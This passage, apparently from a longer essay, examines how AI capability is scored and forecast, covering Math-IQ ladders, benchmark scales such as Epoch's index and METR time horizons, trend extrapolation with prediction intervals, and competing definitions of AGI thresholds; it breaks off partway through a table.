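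*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* uses a competition ladder that reaches unusually far up the human scale. For each rung, the paper divides the number of Americans who clear it in a year by the 4.1 million people in a birth cohort, and calls the resulting score a "Math-IQ". The AIME is an invitational exam for strong school students, and the IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad.

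| Rung | Americans per year | Math-IQ | First AI to clear it, according to the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME qualifier | about 7,000 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| IMO team member | 6 | 170 | AlphaProof (2024) |
| IMO gold medal | about 5 | 171 | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| IMO perfect score | about 0.5 | 177 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0 (2026) |

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that everyone who could clear a rung has done so. Most teenagers never enter these competitions. If ten times as many could qualify for the AIME with the right teaching, its rung would fall from 144 to 132, and the same correction would lower a gold medal from 171 to 163. Counting students again each year they qualify for the AIME causes a smaller error in the other direction. If the average qualifier did so twice, the rung would rise from 144 to 147.

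The figure for team members depends on the number of seats. The table uses 6 because each country can send at most six students to the IMO. With twelve seats, the rung would drop to 168 without any change in students' mathematical ability.

The marks also show how uneven the steps are. AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42, one mark short of gold, Gemini Deep Think scored 35, and the 2026 systems reportedly scored 42. On the ladder, the first gain of 7 marks is worth 1 IQ point and the second is worth 6. AI systems covered the 26 IQ points between the AIME and the IMO team within 2024.

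The essay states that the 2026 systems' perfect scores came from the same official grading as the human contestants' scores, but it doesn't name the graders or quote the organizers, so the claim remains unconfirmed. AI results aren't always officially graded. In 2025, according to the essay, coordinators graded and certified Gemini Deep Think's score of 35, while OpenAI's system got the same score without that certification. Grading matters because Olympiad answers are proofs, and a strict marker can take off a point for a gap in the argument. Losing one point would put the 2026 systems back on the gold-medal rung at 171.

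### Scores without natural units

Most tests designed for AI also have uneven steps, so human norms are only part of the difficulty. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that people do calculations on benchmark scores, such as comparing slopes or extending trends, that make sense only if the scores have natural units. Most benchmarks are collections of varied tasks, and the score is the percentage solved, so how much capability a percentage point represents depends on which tasks the designers chose.

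Lizka uses the example of FrontierMath, whose original three tiers contained 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more of them. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Lizka still thinks such scores are useful for loosely ranking models and for showing that a model can do something new. She has fewer concerns about measures such as the time a tool saves its users, because hours have a meaning outside the test.

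If a score has risen by 5 points a year for a decade, it is reasonable to predict another 5 next year, whatever a point means. But the trend alone doesn't justify predicting that the next 5 points will bring as much new ability as the last 5.

Lewis describes the problem as two links in a chain. The first runs from the score to the thing tested, and the second from the thing tested to what people care about. Both links can be loose and still support a ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But to say they are 50 per cent better, we would need both links to be almost as exact as a law of physics. Sprint times measure speed almost that exactly, but they are a poor measure of how good a footballer is, even though faster players are better on average.

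Even when a score has a natural unit, equal steps in it need not be equal steps in capability. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Minutes form a ratio scale. Lewis gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, as 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. Taking logarithms gives more plausible gaps, but then the analyst is again choosing the spacing.

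Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because the value of a dollar needs less explaining. But extrapolating their trends is still risky. One of Lewis's readers remarked that if the trend in Anthropic's revenue continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

### A scale that does not need a norm group

The main remedy on offer is a latent ability scale, which infers ability from results on many tests of different difficulty. The method, item response theory, comes from education, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI, and the research group Epoch AI uses the approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

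1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. C, D and α are all unknown in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the scores together. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

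Epoch AI illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As capability on the index rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. The same 10-point gain in capability therefore looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

Epoch AI scaled the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for convenience by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. GPT-5 had a score of about 2.7 on the original scale. The rescaled scores look like IQs, but an ECI of 150 doesn't show how many people could match the model.

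Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear: in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis's main objection is to this claim. Solving the formula for capability gives

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the expected score. If α = 1, scores of 50, 73, 88 and 95 per cent are one unit apart. Gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points thus count as equal, and they do so because of the formula. Nobody has measured the ability behind them and found equal steps. In Lewis's view the logistic curve does the job here that the bell curve does for IQ.

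Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted the scores about as well (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). Yet the two curves imply different spacing between scores. With the straight line, going from 73 to 96 per cent is the same size of step as going from 50 to 73, while with the S-curve it is more than twice as large.

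Lewis doesn't think the choice between these curves matters much, because most reasonable ones would still show capability rising along a broadly similar path. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve once it has been shifted and stretched. It isn't obvious why scores on chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all respond to ability in the same way. Without that assumption, the data can be used to rank models but not to measure how far apart they are. Benchmark makers also keep writing tests that separate the latest models, so the scale changes along with the models being measured. Lewis partly attributes an apparent speed-up in 2024 to this.

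On an early version of the scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the data on old models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step seem smaller. Lewis answers that the distances result from the assumptions of the model behind the scale and needn't match anybody's impressions.

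The index is still worth using because its spacing doesn't depend on how much people differ, and harder benchmarks can extend it beyond the best human. Ho and colleagues also didn't use dates to calculate it, yet the capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time. When they refitted the scale on 100 random selections of benchmarks, the yearly gain was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 per cent of them, around a central estimate of 0.55.

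Capability on the index also predicts METR's time horizons. A line fitted to about 60 per cent of the models had an R² of 0.85 on the rest, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. This is decent evidence that the index captures something beyond the benchmarks it combines, though it is weaker than it looks because METR fits its horizons with the same kind of logistic curve. The index is better than IQ for comparing one year's progress with another's, but small changes in its slope deserve some suspicion.

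### Putting people on the index

The index lacks the comparison with people that made IQ attractive. When someone asked about this in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the reply was that no human baseline existed yet. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, posted by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in March 2026, tried to supply one. The lab collected human scores from published studies and treated each group of people as another AI model in the calculation. The results are on the original scale, where GPT-5 scored 2.81 in this fit.

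| Group | Capability | When the best AI models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not by March 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | not by March 2026 |

Another estimate of the human range puts the average human and the top performer 4 units apart, which is about seven years of progress at 0.55 units a year. Half of that distance lies above the domain expert, so an AI that had just passed typical experts would still be about 2 units below the top performer.

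The estimate is based on very few people, with only two to four scores in most groups. The top performer combines two people, a leading player of a geography game and a three-time IMO gold medallist, who each scored 90 per cent on a different benchmark. The medallist's score was for a whole set of mathematics problems, but the lab compared it with models' scores on only the hardest level. The skilled generalist's score on the mathematics benchmark came from one computer science student.

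The order of the human groups also depends on which benchmarks are included and how missing scores are handled. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, because they are easy for people and have been hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human came out above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. The calculation estimates difficulty mainly from models' scores, so average humans got a lot of credit for common-sense questions, and they had no recorded scores on the hardest science questions. When the lab filled some of the gaps with guessed scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human.

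More data would probably help, but using a single scale may be the problem. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and also that their abilities are jagged. Its team proposes defining a moderate set of basic abilities beforehand instead of extracting a few factors from whatever benchmarks exist. A forecaster would then have several trends to extend and would have to say which ability the forecast is about.

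## From a trend line to a predicted date

Most predictions of when AI will reach a given score follow the same five steps. The forecaster collects the scores of frontier models, chooses a curve, fits it to the scores, extends it past the latest one, and reads off the date when it reaches the target score. This takes minutes in a spreadsheet, but working out how wrong the date could be takes longer and is easy to skip.

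### Fitting a line and extending it

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better first example than an IQ test because it has no top score. Epoch AI now builds it from 41 benchmarks and publishes the date and score of each record. The table lists these records from the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) up to GPT-5.

| Model | Release date | Index |
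|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |

Record scores tend to overstate ability a little, because the record often goes to the luckiest of several good models. Suppose five equally able models take an IQ test, each with an independent error of 8 points. On average, the best of the five scores will be about 9 points above their true level. With two models the excess is about 4.5 points, and with ten it is about 12. So as more companies build leading models, the record can rise several points even if no model is better than before.

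The simplest curve is a straight line, score = a + b × time. Least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the scores. For the six scores above, the slope b is 14.0 points a year. The typical gap between a score and the line is s = √(sum of squared gaps / (n − 2)), where n is the number of scores. Here s is 1.1 points.

On 9 June 2026, ten months after GPT-5, the extended line stands at 162.0. The 95 per cent prediction interval for a new score on that date is

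162.0 ± t\* × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here xᵢ are the dates of the scores, x̄ is their average and x₀ is the date of the forecast. Inside the root, the 1 stands for the scatter of the new score, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true line. The term 1/n covers uncertainty about the line's height and shrinks as scores accumulate. The last term covers uncertainty about the slope. An error in the slope shifts the forecast in proportion to its distance from the average date, so this term grows with the square of that distance. It is smaller when the dates are spread out, since six scores over two years determine the slope more precisely than six scores in one spring. The multiplier t\* comes from Student's t-distribution. With plenty of data it is 1.96, but with six scores it is 2.78, because s is then only a rough estimate.

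For June 2026 the three terms are 1, 0.17 and 2.83, so most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. The interval is 162.0 ± 6.1, or 156 to 168. The record on that day was 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

To predict a date, the forecaster finds where the line on the same chart reaches a given score. It reaches 160 on 17 April 2026, and the band around it covers 160 from mid-December 2025 to the end of October 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro crossed 160 on 23 April, six days after the predicted date. Such a small error is mostly luck, because records come with model releases, and those releases were about 53 days apart on average. A forecaster in August 2025 would also have had slightly different numbers, because Epoch AI keeps updating the index.

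### From points to months

With a straight line, the time until the crossing is

T = (threshold − current score) / slope

An AI system that scores 125 on an IQ scale is 20 points below a threshold of 145. An error in the current score also changes the predicted date, and a single result on Mensa Norway's test has a standard error of about 8 points. The table gives the time to reach 145 for three slopes and three true starting scores.

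| Slope (points a year) | True score 133 | True score 125 | True score 117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 20 | 7 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 40 | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

An 8-point error moves the predicted date further when progress is slower: by about 5 months if scores rise 20 points a year, and by nearly 10 months if they rise 10 points a year.

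A symmetric error in the slope produces a lopsided error in the date, because the time remaining is the number of points left to gain divided by the slope. If 20 points remain and the best estimate of the slope is 20 points a year, the central date is 12 months away. If the 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from 10 to 30 points a year, the date range runs from 8 months to 24, or from 4 months before the central date to 12 months after it.

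With noisier data, the interval for the slope might run from −4 to 44. At 44 points a year, the line reaches 145 in five and a half months. As the slope approaches zero, T grows without limit, and at zero the line never reaches 145. The interval for the date then has a lower end but no upper end. A frontier score can't fall, so a forecaster may rule out negative slopes, but the record could stop rising. An average date is then meaningless, because even a small chance of never crossing makes it infinite. The forecaster can still report a median date or the probability of a crossing by a fixed date.

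### A forecast of 170 on a test that stops at 145

The conference paper by Jaš goes through all five steps with IQ scores. It takes the top monthly scores in the TrackingAI ranking from May 2024 to September 2025, fits one straight line to the Mensa Norway results and another to the private test, and extends both by a year. These are the dates on which the lines reach each level:

| IQ | Mensa Norway | Private test |
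|---|---|---|
| 100 | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| 120 | June 2025 | November 2025 |
| 140 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| 145 | – | September 2026 |
| 160 | May 2026 | – |
| 170 | September 2026 | – |

The slopes are about 40 points a year on the public test and 32 on the private one. The paper's text dates the final scores to "mid-2026", but its tables date them to September. The lines fit some known scores badly. TrackingAI had o1 at 120 on the public test in autumn 2024, when the line was at about 90. CryptoSlate reported 116 for o3 on the private test in April 2025, when the line was at 100. A fitted line needn't pass through every point, but misses of 30 and 16 points are large compared with a 20-point step in the table. The monthly data may have left these scores out.

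The paper's text gives no prediction interval. With one score a month for 17 months and a typical gap of 8 points between score and line, the interval a year ahead is roughly ±24 points. The Mensa forecast for September 2026 becomes 170 ± 24, or 146 to 194. Even this interval is too narrow if one model led the ranking for several months in a row, because a monthly list counts the same result more than once.

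Jaš also simulated the scores with a jump-diffusion model, which financial economists use for share prices. It adds random fluctuations and occasional jumps to a steady drift. The average of 100 simulated paths was about 170 for Mensa Norway and 154 for the private test by late 2026, which Jaš presents as further support for the straight lines. This is weak support, because both methods start from the same scores and Jaš chose the factor of 0.5 that scales all the movements in the simulation. The average also doesn't show the spread between the paths, which is the main reason for simulating them. The paper is useful here as an example of the method but not as an authority, especially since its reference list includes an article whose identifier ends in "12345", which looks like a placeholder.

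At first the Mensa forecast did well. In December 2025 the trend line was at 143, and Dogra listed GPT-5.2 Pro at 147. By early April 2026 the line had risen to 157, while CryptoSlate listed GPT-5.4 Pro at 150, 7 points lower. The test's own scale stops at 145, and even if TrackingAI extends it by 3 IQ points per puzzle, a perfect score on Mensa Norway's 35 puzzles earns only 151. A score of 160 would take 38 right answers, and 170 would take 41 or 42.

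So no model, however capable, could have met the targets for May and September 2026. The 19-point gap between 151 and 170 is how far the trend line ran past the test's maximum score, so it isn't evidence that AI progress slowed in 2026.

The private test allows a fairer check. The line was at about 123 in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 127. Aigazine reports a similar score of 126 for xAI's Grok-4 Expert Mode, without a date. Reaching the target of 145 by September 2026 required another 18 points in nine months, or 24 a year. The best private score had risen 11 points between April and December 2025, or about 16 a year, and at that pace it would reach 145 around January 2027. The later date is more plausible on these figures, though an error of 8 points in either score would change the pace greatly.

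Maxim Lott, who runs TrackingAI, was more cautious with his own data. On his worded version of the Mensa test, ChatGPT-4 scored 85 in March 2024 and o1 scored 120 that autumn. A line through these two OpenAI models' scores rises by about 70 points a year and reaches 140 in early 2025. Lott instead expected AI to start scoring above 140 in 2026, which implies a rise of roughly 9 to 15 points a year after o1.

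Lott didn't say which version of the test his forecast was for, and whether he was right depends on the version. With worded puzzles, the record went from 136 in April 2025 to 147 in December, so AI passed 140 before 2026. With pictures, the record was still 135 in December 2025 and reached 145 in 2026, as he expected. On the private test, the best score by the end of 2025 was only 127, 20 points below the worded record.

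### An exponential or an S-curve

A prediction interval assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right kind of curve, so it doesn't account for the chance that the true path bends differently. The best-documented dispute over the choice of curve concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

METR calculates it in two stages, which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out before criticizing the result. It gives models 170 tasks, for which it has estimates of how long people take. For each model it then finds the horizon h that best fits

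probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task, β controls how quickly success falls off with longer tasks, and σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ) is the logistic function that Epoch's index also uses. In the second stage METR fits a straight line to log h against release date. A straight line in logarithms is exponential growth in minutes. For 15 record-setting models since 2019 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and the line explained 98 per cent of the variation in log h.

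For an exponential, the crossing time is

T = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach that length in 27 months, in spring 2028. If it doubles every four months, a pace METR saw signs of from 2024, it would take 15 months, until spring 2027.

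Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same 15 models. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, is steepest halfway up and then levels off. They put the halfway point at 6 June 2025, a date already in the past. METR had also tried an S-curve but had placed the halfway point far in the future. Ge and colleagues' curve gives a crossing date for a threshold of one month of work only if that threshold is below the curve's ceiling.

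The two teams probably disagree because they measured errors differently. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimized them in its logarithm. In minutes, a 10 per cent miss gives a squared error of 0.04 on a 2-minute horizon and 225 on a 150-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues' curve therefore depends almost entirely on the few most recent models, and recent progress looked fairly straight. In logarithms, a 10 per cent miss counts the same for a model from 2019 as for one from 2025.

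By Ge and colleagues' measure, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, since METR's curve wasn't meant to minimize that error. They also tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

Later models provide a better test. An S-curve can't double after its halfway point, because its ceiling is only twice its height there. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, after the supposed halfway point, with a horizon of 293 minutes. Ten weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached 2.5 times that. The simple S-curve was wrong unless measurement error explains much of the difference.

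Ge and colleagues have a second model that this does not refute. It treats a model's horizon as a product:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents what a language model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and each part follows its own S-curve. The paper estimates that base ability reached its halfway point in November 2024 and that reasoning reaches its own in June 2026. It also proves that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially as long as new curves keep starting, and flattens after the last one. On this account, extending METR's trend assumes that someone will find another improvement as big as reasoning. The two models' forecasts stay close until about July 2026, so the results from February 2026 can't show which model is more accurate.

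The paper acknowledges that its product model has more parameters than METR's line, assumes that the parts multiply, and leaves out other sources of progress such as better training data. It calls continued exponential growth plausible and offers the plateau as an alternative that fits the data about as well.

The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling, so forecasters can't distinguish it from an exponential until the forecast based on the wrong curve is already failing. An exponential that matches the S-curve at the start is less than 5 per cent higher three units before the halfway point (in the x of the logistic function), and twice as high at the halfway point.

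### Choices that move the slope

Analysts who agree on the curve still have to choose where the data begin. Ho and colleagues fitted one line to all the record-setting models on the original scale of Epoch's index and found a slope of 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they allowed the line to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after.

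Both slopes lie outside the interval for the single line. That interval shows how precisely the data determine the average slope, assuming the slope is constant. A gain of 1.65 units takes 3 years at the average pace, 2.4 years at the later pace and 4.7 years at the earlier pace.

The evidence that the bend is real is mixed. When Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of cases on average. The acceleration in the real data, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of the twofold change they were looking for. On the other hand, the bend comes a few months before the first reasoning models, and METR's horizons seem to have started growing faster in the same year. That agreement makes a pure false alarm less likely, though any overlap between METR's tasks and the benchmarks would make it weaker evidence.

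The choice of models matters as much as the choice of dates. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year. At these rates, a 20-point gain would take 17 months at the frontier and 40 months for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who tracks only one kind of model, because a company or regulator cares about it, may therefore predict a date about two years later than one who tracks the frontier.

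A different analysis of the same raw results can change the scores. In March 2026 METR revised its modelling, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, so if it applied equally to every model, it would delay the date the trend crosses a given threshold by 1.3 months at a four-month doubling time.

A cut that applies only to the newest models also flattens the trend. If a series covers one year with a doubling time of four months, lowering just its last point by 20 per cent raises the doubling time, measured between the end points, to 4.5 months. The predicted wait for month-long tasks then grows from 15 months to more than 18, even though no model's performance has changed.

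### When the test changes partway

A change in the measuring instrument can bend a trend in the same way, and the usual interval doesn't account for this either. Fabricio Costa tried to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support a forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) instead audits 62 AI systems, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026.

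Seven of these systems had scores on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's time horizon. Costa compared the two with the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, version 1.1 would multiply every horizon by the same factor, and the doubling time would stay the same. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A model with twice the horizon of another on version 1.0 therefore has about 2.3 times its horizon on version 1.1. For the same models and release dates, a doubling time of seven months on version 1.0 would become 5.8 months on version 1.1, with a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval for β.

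The comparison includes only seven systems. No single one produced the result, since the slope stayed between 1.13 and 1.28 when each was left out in turn. But a comparison this small has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a distortion only if the distortion is about 25 per cent or larger. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 per cent distortion as reliably would require 23 to 31 systems to take both versions. The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, which they aren't.

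Whether a new test's scores look like the old test's scores plus a constant can depend on the scale. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a logistic scale the slope was 0.98, close to the 1 expected if the scores differ only by a constant. On plain percentages it was 1.31, and on logarithms of the percentages it was 1.98. An analyst who joins the two series has to pick one of these scales, and often does so without noticing.

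Too few systems have the data needed to predict scores from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, instead of from dates. Only seven of Costa's 62 systems had both a published compute estimate and a METR horizon. Companies with closed models mostly don't disclose their compute, and none of the 35 open-weight systems (which anyone can download) had a METR horizon. Which data are missing depends on company policy, so it would be a mistake to treat them as missing at random.

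METR also supplied 52 of the 71 main quantitative results in the audit, or 73 per cent. The formula for the prediction interval assumes that each score is independent evidence, but scores from the same tasks and the same analysis share errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, 52 scores would estimate an average about as precisely as three independent ones. Shared errors can distort the slope if they change over time, for example when a set of tasks suits the newest models better than the old ones. A constant shared error only raises or lowers the whole line.

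Costa's percentages describe a hand-picked sample, not the whole field. The IQ evidence is even narrower, because Jaš, Dogra and CryptoSlate all took their numbers from TrackingAI. Finding the same trend in all three is therefore no stronger evidence than finding it in one.

### How well extended trends have held up

Extrapolation is still a reasonable place to start. It takes little work, anyone can repeat it, and it gives a definite number that we can check against later scores. It also doesn't require a theory of why AI improves. More elaborate methods need extra assumptions, and a dozen records provide little data to check them.

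Some trends have lasted. METR's trend stayed exponential from 2019 into 2025, although its doubling time shortened. On Epoch's index, the line through the six records up to GPT-5 was within half a point of the record ten months later. A forecast that Ho and colleagues published in late 2025 is also doing well so far. They extended their trend of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points a year on the index's current scale, to October 2028. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose by 15 points a year, which is slightly faster than they forecast but within their interval of about 11 to 16.

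Their forecast for October 2028 is a score of 4.4 units, up from 2.65 for GPT-5. To make this easier to picture, they convert it to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The horizon grows exponentially with the score, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the horizon. An extra 0.1 units makes the horizon 45 per cent longer. The weeks also seem to be counted round the clock, since the paper's formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

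Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest. They fitted a line to the records up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and compared its predictions with the following year's results. The predictions were slightly too low. They had picked that date because it was the hardest one for the method, so a small miss is a good result.

A shorter series gives a much worse forecast from the same date. The current version of the index has five records from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, rising from 126.2 to 130.0. GPT-4's score was so high for its time that the next record took almost a year and beat it by only 0.3 points. A line through these five records rises by 2.3 points a year and predicts 131 for August 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 124 to 138, but GPT-5 scored 150. The record had already exceeded the interval's upper limit of 134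 in the second week of September 2024, when o1-mini scored 136.6.

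## Why forecasts are built on thresholds, and what crossing one shows

A trend line gives a forecast date only after someone chooses a threshold. Maxim Lott chose an IQ of 140, and Jaš used round numbers up to 170. If scores rise 20 points a year, choosing 160 instead of 140 makes the forecast date a year later, so the threshold can matter as much as the slope.

The main benefit of a threshold is that other people can check the forecast. They can check whether an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025, whereas no result could refute "AI will get much better at mathematics". Even the gold-medal forecast needed rules about what would count. On the prediction market Manifold, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* relied on the verdict of two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The traders discussed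 whether OpenAI's o3 could settle the question by reaching gold on the 2024 exam. One expected the judges to reject any model trained after the exam it took, because its training data might include the questions and answers.

People can also agree in advance on what they will do when AI crosses a threshold, which makes the crossing harder to explain away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, advises governments to set such triggers now. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.) In one of its examples, planners who had assumed slow progress should revise their plans once an AI system completes software projects of several weeks by itself.

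Finally, reaching some levels of performance changes what people can use a system for. Machine translation saves a translator some time if she still has to check every sentence, but if nobody has to check the output, the customer may not need her.

### Thresholds defined by human standing

Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do most of what a human mind can do. To make this checkable, people usually define AGI by comparison with humans, but the comparisons differ a lot.

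On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for a date in January 2020, and the question was still open in October 2025. An older version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, has the conditions in full. A single system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal;
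- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

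The SAT condition is equivalent to a standard score of +0.67, or an IQ of 110, with that year's students as the norm group. Anthony described all four conditions as easy for a typical college-educated person, although three in four students who sit the SAT fall short of the SAT condition. The limit of ten exams in the training data guards against contamination, but outsiders can rarely check whether a system meets it, because companies seldom publish their training data. Metaculus accepts a credible statement from the developers instead of a demonstration. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote on it.

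*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed "Levels of AGI" based on percentiles of "skilled adults", meaning adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, the norm group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. To be assigned a level, a system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to put a number on "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent.

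*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". It divides that thinking into ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, and gives each a weight of 10 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

The most demanding definition is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. An AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The comparison uses professionals' 2025 performance, so the threshold won't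 rise if AI helps workers improve.

| Threshold | Norm group | Percentile | Standard score | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, SAT condition | SAT takers that year | 75 | +0.67 | one of four conditions |
| Competent AGI | skilled adults | 50 | 0 | most cognitive tasks |
| Expert AGI | skilled adults | 90 | +1.28 | most cognitive tasks |
| Exceptional AGI | skilled adults | 99 | +2.33 | most cognitive tasks |
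| Artificial superintelligence | all humans | above everyone | none | most cognitive tasks |
| *A Definition of AGI* | well-educated adults | not given | not given | all ten abilities |
| Forecasting Research Institute | professionals in each occupation | 90 | +1.28 | 90% of tasks in every occupation |

Expert AGI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI have the same standard score, but a system could reach the first and still be far from the second. It might be excellent at most tasks but very bad at a few that some occupations depend on, or it might cost too much.

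Differences in wording can move forecasts by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Full automation also requires employers to use the machines, but that seems unlikely to take 69 years, so part of the gap probably reflects how people react to the two phrases.

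### Conventional and consequential thresholds

A law graduate who misses the bar exam's pass mark by one point can't practise, although she knows about as much law as someone who just passed. The mark matters to her because the state attaches a licence to it. GPT-4 got no licence, so for a model the mark is only a convention. An IQ of 140 and the 90th percentile are conventions too. Ability rises gradually through all these levels, which were chosen for convenience.

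A threshold is consequential if a system just above it can do a job that a system just below it can't. The clearest way for this to happen is a task with many steps that all have to succeed. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

pⁿ

A system that is 95 per cent reliable on each step completes a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time, and one that is 99 per cent reliable completes it 82 per cent of the time. The table also shows how many steps a system can attempt with an even chance of finishing. The last column converts each level of reliability to an IQ, using an imaginary test of single steps on which people average 70 per cent with an SD of 15 percentage points.

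| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at an even chance | IQ on the single-step test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 1 | 80 |
| 70% | about 1 in 1,250 | 2 | 100 |
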